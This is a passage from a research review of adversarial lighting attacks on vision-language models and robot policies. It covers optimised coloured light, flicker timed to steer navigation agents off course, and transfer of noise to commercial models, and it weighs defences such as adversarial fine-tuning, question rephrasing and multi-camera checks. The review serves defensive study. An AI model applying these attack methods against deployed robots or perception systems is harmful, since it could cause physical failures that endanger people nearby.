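| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 26% | 48% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

Searching for harmful light settings matters more in Eva-VLA than it did in FLARE. Random light caused about half of the added failures for OpenVLA-OFT, a fifth for UniVLA and very few for π0.5. One explanation is that random settings in Eva-VLA are often harmless because its light has no colour, whereas FLARE's random spotlights could be any colour. Liu and colleagues also excluded settings that would leave the picture far too bright or dark.

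This difference may also help explain why π0.5 failed only 12 per cent of simulated tasks under Eva-VLA's worst light but 75 per cent of attempts under FLARE's real spotlight. The version in FLARE had also learned its task from just 50 demonstrations and already failed 22.5 per cent of the time in normal light. A model's name is evidently a poor guide to how well a robot will handle changes in lighting.

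Liu and colleagues then added the harmful lighting to π0.5's training data. Failures under optimised light fell from 12.3 to 6.3 per cent, while failures in normal light rose from 4 to 5 per cent. After this training, the optimised light therefore raised the failure rate by only about one percentage point. They did not report a test like FLARE's on greyscale images, but training with colourless light is less likely to teach the model to ignore colour.

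All of these figures are simulated. Liu and colleagues also tried strong lighting on a real arm, but the main text gives only examples of failure, without success rates. The comparison with ITA is still useful because the two attacks use similar lights. ITA lowered LLaVA's scores for captions and answers, and Eva-VLA made OpenVLA fail at tasks, so this kind of light can disrupt both text and movement, though perhaps in different ways. For example, a robot can recognise a bowl and still miss it by two centimetres, which a caption would not reveal.

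### Household lamps and robots that navigate

A robot moving through a home passes under many lamps and may have to cope when someone turns one off. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, tested this entirely in simulation. Their two navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe (unrelated to the FLARE attack), had to find an object, fetch one or visit every room. The researchers report 576 episodes, but the three test sets they list contain 200, 200 and 172, or 572 in total.

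Li and colleagues first ran SPOC on the 200 object-finding episodes at 21 brightness levels, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate rose and fell without a clear trend, and was nearly ten percentage points higher at the best level than at the worst. They conclude that even moderate changes in brightness can affect navigation.

That gap is weak evidence by itself. SPOC succeeds in about half of these episodes, so its success rate over 200 of them has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Across 21 separate samples of that size, the best and worst rates would typically differ by about 13 points even if brightness had no effect. Using the same 200 episodes each time reduces the expected gap, but only comparing results episode by episode would show how much of the observed gap came from the light.

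The attack has two modes. In the static mode, the brightness stays the same throughout an episode. The search tries one slightly brighter and one slightly darker setting, usually moves towards the one that leaves the robot further from its goal, and stops as soon as the robot fails. The search gives more weight to the robot's distance from the goal late in the episode, because a robot can often correct an early detour. This weighting raised the attack's success rate by up to five percentage points over equal weights.

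In the switched mode, the attacker can turn the light on or off at every step. The program calculates which way the robot would head with the light on and with it off, then chooses the setting that turns the robot further from its goal. The table gives the share of previously successful episodes that failed.

| Robot model and task | Random brightness | Static attack | Static and switched attack |
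|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23% | 60% | 96% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 24% | 52% | 71% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12% | 47% | 53% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17% | 69% | 94% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15% | 57% | 75% |

Some of these failures might have happened without any change in the light. Li and colleagues say the robot picks its actions at random, with some more likely than others, so it may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The published percentages for SPOC's object-finding task correspond to 99, 102 and 106 successful episodes in different rows, which suggests that results varied between runs in normal light.

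The static search makes this worse because it gives the robot many chances to fail and stops at the first failure. If a robot failed 5 per cent of repeat runs by chance, 20 runs would include at least one failure 64 per cent of the time. Repeating each episode the same number of times in unchanged light would show how much the brightness contributed. Without that control, the figures for the static attack are probably too high.

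Switching the light also has its largest effects only when the number of switches is unlimited. With a limit of three, the attack on SPOC's object-finding succeeded in 65 per cent of episodes, compared with 96 per cent without a limit. Much of the effect on this task comes from flicker, regardless of its timing. When Li and colleagues switched the light just as often but at random moments, the attack still succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes. Careful timing raised the success rate by only one percentage point when SPOC had to visit every room, but by 5 to 19 points on FLaRe's three tasks.

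Someone with access to a smart bulb could make it flicker, but could not easily copy the timed attack. The timed attack requires running the robot's model at every step on two images, one with the light on and one with it off, and knowing where the robot is and where it is going.

Only the static mode is relevant to a LLaVA-style model that describes single photographs, and a real camera's automatic exposure would partly undo a simple change in brightness. The switched mode would matter more for a model that describes video or gives a robot step-by-step directions. Li and colleagues' results don't show how LLaVA would perform in that role, since neither SPOC nor FLaRe generates text about what its camera records.

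## What defences exist, and do newer models resist better?

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack, and the main experiments on LightD don't include one either. The candidates come from other research, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Evidence | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Tests with light, shadow or darkness | Training on badly lit images, adding a map of local contrast, brightening dark pictures, adding an event camera |
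| Tests with other attacks on images | Retraining CLIP on attacked images, rephrasing the question, JPEG compression, filtering image features, patch defences |
| Reasoning only | Voting over video frames, a second viewpoint, detecting odd patches of light |

Even the first row contains little direct evidence. Its attack tests used image classifiers or robots, and its VLM tests used dim or overexposed pictures not optimised to cause errors.

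### Retraining CLIP on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning alternates between altering training images to fool the current image encoder and updating the encoder's weights so that it handles those images correctly (*Finetune Like You Pretrain*, 2026). *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) credits TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) as the first method to make zero-shot classification more robust this way. TeCoA puts each class label into the same fixed phrase and trains the encoder to match attacked images to the right phrase. FARE (2024) needs no labels because it trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without further training.

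Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, compared these encoders with their own method, which rephrases the question. The attack used gradients to add noise that changed each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 (7B) in per cent on VQA-v2 (questions about photographs) and ImageNet-D (generated pictures of objects).

| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
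|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| JPEG compression | not reported | 68 | not reported | 51 |

FARE recovered 62 per cent of the question-answering accuracy lost to the attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 3.4 points, compared with 7.5 points for TeCoA.

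Later methods try to improve this trade-off. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to brief fine-tuning at the end, so it trains an encoder called ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* argues against fine-tuning on a classification dataset, because CLIP learned from captions. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* replaces TeCoA's fixed phrase with richer descriptions. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4 per cent over FARE under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255.

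Robustness to noise doesn't necessarily extend to other image changes or to difficult pictures that contain no noise. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary version in most of its tests on natural but challenging images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which LLaVA, using a FARE encoder trained on noise, captions a picture of a vase on a table at increasing levels of blur. At the third level, the caption became "A view of a room with a window". This example covers only one picture and tests blur, not lighting.

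### Why training on faint noise may not help against a triangle

If MSLA uses the standard mixing formula, a half-opaque blue triangle on a pale grey wall lowers the red and green values by 100 each. A typical training limit for FARE is 4, so this is 25 times the largest change the encoder was trained on. If the triangle covers 5.2 per cent of the picture, the root-mean-square change over the whole picture is about 19, still almost five times the limit.

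Whether a defence works depends on the type of change to the image as well as its size. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial noise mostly alters fine detail. An encoder can learn to resist this noise by relying more on broad shapes and colours, but that may not help against a coloured triangle, because the triangle is also a broad, coloured shape.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) examined this mismatch in ordinary classifiers, using patterned eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs. Models trained against small pixel changes resisted those changes much better than they resisted the physical attacks. The paper proposed training on images partly covered by an adversarial rectangle, but *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) reports that this defence fails against small pixel changes.

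The obvious way to train a model against MSLA is to use images with coloured triangles that brighten the scene as a real lamp would. Developers would then have to check that the model still uses colour, since Watanabe and colleagues found that training on shifted hues can make a robot ignore colour.

Some patch defences instead clean the image before the model receives it. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) broke two of these with patches that accounted for the cleaning step. It also proposed calculating upper and lower limits on a classifier's outputs for any patch of a given size. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no such patch can change the answer. A projected triangle could fit within the size limit, but the guarantee assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same, and a torch also spills light around the triangle and can change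 the camera's exposure.

### Shadows, uneven light and darkness

The closest thing to a tested defence against MSLA was designed for road signs. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) gives the classifier both the image and an adaptive threshold map, which marks each pixel as light or dark compared with its surroundings. A shadow dims a sign's letters and their background by about the same factor, so the letters still stand out in the map, although the shadow's edge may appear too.

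The same reasoning applies to coloured light if the map is made separately for red, green and blue and the light doesn't overload the sensor. But the defence was not tested on other light attacks because the equipment was impractical to obtain. CLIP would also need retraining to use the extra map, and the map would be less informative for a plain bowl than for a printed sign.

In *Non-uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2025) added unevenly lit images to the training set of older image classifiers. They report a significant improvement against the same simulated attack, but this result doesn't show whether the training would help against a different pattern of light.

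Colour correction takes less computing but is poorly suited to a small patch of light. If a lamp doubles the blue light over 5 per cent of a uniform grey picture, the average intensity of blue light rises by 5 per cent. A white-balance program that evens out the averages then divides the blue intensity everywhere by 1.05, which leaves the patch with twice as much blue as the rest of the picture. A program that corrected each area separately could remove the patch, but it would also drain the colour from a blue mug. A relighting model has the same difficulty, because it must estimate which colours belong to the objects.

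Programs that brighten dark pictures give mixed results. *DarkQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about dimly lit rooms, found that their effects on VLMs were unstable. *SynDORBench* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains for several models from simulated night vision. Neither paper tested a local patch of light.

### Asking the question in several ways

PDA, which stands for Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation, leaves the model and the picture alone and changes the question:

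1. A language model that never receives the picture rewrites the question in five ways.
2. It breaks each version into three simpler questions, for example about an object's colour or position. The VLM answers all 15.
3. The language model combines each set of three answers into one, and the majority of the five results wins.

A lighter version skips the simpler questions. It might turn a choice between "t-shirt" and "jeans" into one between upper-body and lower-body clothing.

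PDA has the highest accuracy under attack in the table, but some of that isn't protection. It also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D pictures by 13 points, so it may just help LLaVA answer. The attack may also have been weak. When Xu and colleagues raised the noise limit from 2 to 8 out of 255, the undefended model's accuracy on questions fell only from 45 to 39 per cent. When they designed the noise to account for PDA's rephrasing, PDA's accuracy on questions was still 70 to 74 per cent.

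The full method took 15.5 seconds per picture on the larger LLaVA-1.5, compared with 4.5 without it. The lightest version took 5.5 seconds.

LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question, so all 15 of PDA's questions use the same visual tokens. If a light attack has removed the position of a clock's hands from those tokens, rewording the question can't restore it. PDA could still help when the tokens contain the right information but one wording leads the language model to use it badly.

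The JPEG result shows that a gain against noise may not carry over to light. Compressing the picture, which requires no retraining, gave nearly the same accuracy under attack as FARE because JPEG discards fine detail and much of the noise with it. A flat triangle dozens of pixels wide would survive compression almost unchanged.

Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, filter the encoder's features instead. They rebuild the features from a small number of simple patterns to remove irregular noise, then mix in a little of the original features. Under attack, the share of searches in which CLIP's first result was correct rose from 7.5 to 19.8 per cent on Flickr30K and from 3.8 to 11.9 per cent on COCO, so CLIP was still wrong more than 80 per cent of the time on both. The filter might also fail to remove a lighting attack shaped like a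 plain triangle, because the triangle is itself a simple pattern.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes R-TPT, which makes altered copies of the image and gives the most weight to those on which CLIP is most confident. This could work well if some copies are crops that leave out the triangle, but it would work badly if the triangle lies on the object, because those crops may leave out the object too.

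### Voting over video frames

A camera that records video can classify several frames and take the most common label. Suppose there are only two possible labels and each frame's error is independent of the others. The chance that the vote is wrong is then:

| Frames in the vote | 30% of frames wrong | 70% of frames wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 15 | 5% | 95% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% |

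Voting reduces errors when 30 per cent of the votes are wrong, but increases them when 70 per cent are. With more than two labels, the right one can still win with 30 per cent of the votes if the rest are split among several wrong labels. An untargeted attack might split them this way, but a fixed triangle on a fixed object is more likely to cause the same mistake repeatedly.

Majority voting across frames may not correct errors under a fixed light, because those errors aren't independent. If ten scenes have an average frame error rate of 30 per cent, a vote over many frames corrects all ten when the errors are spread evenly across scenes, but corrects nothing when every frame is wrong in three scenes and the other seven have no errors. MSLA's tripod frames are nearly identical, so they could produce the second pattern. Moving the camera may not be enough to prevent this, as Zhong and colleagues'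 shadow kept working while the camera approached the sign.

Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they asked LLaVA the same question about each attacked picture several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy on VQA-v2 rose only from 45 to 49 per cent.

### A second camera, another sensor or an alarm

A second camera provides a more different view than the next frame from the same camera, because the triangle appears in a different place and shape. If each camera were independently wrong 30 per cent of the time, both would be wrong 9 per cent of the time and exactly one would be wrong 42 per cent of the time. A disagreement doesn't show which camera is right, but the system can respond by stopping or asking a person.

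It is optimistic to assume that the two cameras fail independently, since both record the same triangle on the same object. The projector pattern that Gnanasambandam and colleagues made for a stop sign still worked after the camera moved by 30 degrees, so the two cameras may need to be far apart. An attacker who knows about both cameras could also search for a triangle that works from both positions.

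Other types of sensor could avoid some of these problems. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures. *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) combined an event camera with a VLM, and the combined system stayed accurate in very dark and very bright scenes where a model without the camera failed. But an event camera would record almost nothing in a still scene under a steady torch, and once the camera moved, it would record the triangle's edges along with the object's. A depth sensor would be less affected by the triangle's colour, but its data can't be used to read a clock or tell a red ball from a blue one.

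A system could also raise an alarm when it detects a bright patch with straight edges. Sunlight through a window makes such patches too, so false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless scenes. If one scene in 10,000 is under attack, only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

### Do newer models resist better?

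Nobody appears to have published a physical light attack on a current frontier model. The models that MSLA and LightD attacked date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on newer models comes from tests with ordinary bad lighting and digital noise.

*DarkQA* describes late-2025 VLMs as brittle in the dark. *SynDORBench*, from September 2026, found that no model reached an F1-score of 0.8 at night, although many easily did by day. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, smaller models tended to do better than larger ones.

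*ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested models on a robot under real coloured light, with the whole workspace lit in blue, red, pink, green or warm white. Every model did notably worse on two tasks that required finding particular blocks. Nobody had optimised the light to cause errors, and each task had only five attempts per colour.

Newer open models are harder to attack through a copied encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's public weights unchanged, but Li, Yang and colleagues note in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* that Qwen2.5-VL and similar models also train the image encoder. An attacker's public copy therefore no longer matches the model's encoder exactly. Li and colleagues still produced faint noise that transferred to recent models, by suppressing the encoder's most distinctive features and training a stand-in for the layer that connects it to the language model. Caption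 scores fell by 58 per cent on average, and accuracy on questions by 32 per cent.

To test closed models, Xu and colleagues added noise to images to fool LLaVA, then sent the images to three commercial services. The table gives accuracy on these images in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 | 76 | 81 | 90 |
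| Claude | 61 | 70 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemini | 67 | 72 | 76 | 86 |

These scores are much higher than LLaVA's under direct attack, but they don't show that the closed models are more robust, because the noise was designed for LLaVA. Without scores on the clean images, it's also impossible to tell how much accuracy the closed models lost. PDA's gains are hard to interpret too, because it also improved LLaVA's answers about clean ImageNet-D pictures.

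A visible triangle may transfer to other models better than noise made for LLaVA, because the triangle doesn't depend on the fine details of one encoder. But it may transfer worse if a stronger model recognises the triangle as light and describes the object correctly. Zhao and colleagues could test this by asking current models the same questions about their existing video frames, with and without the light.
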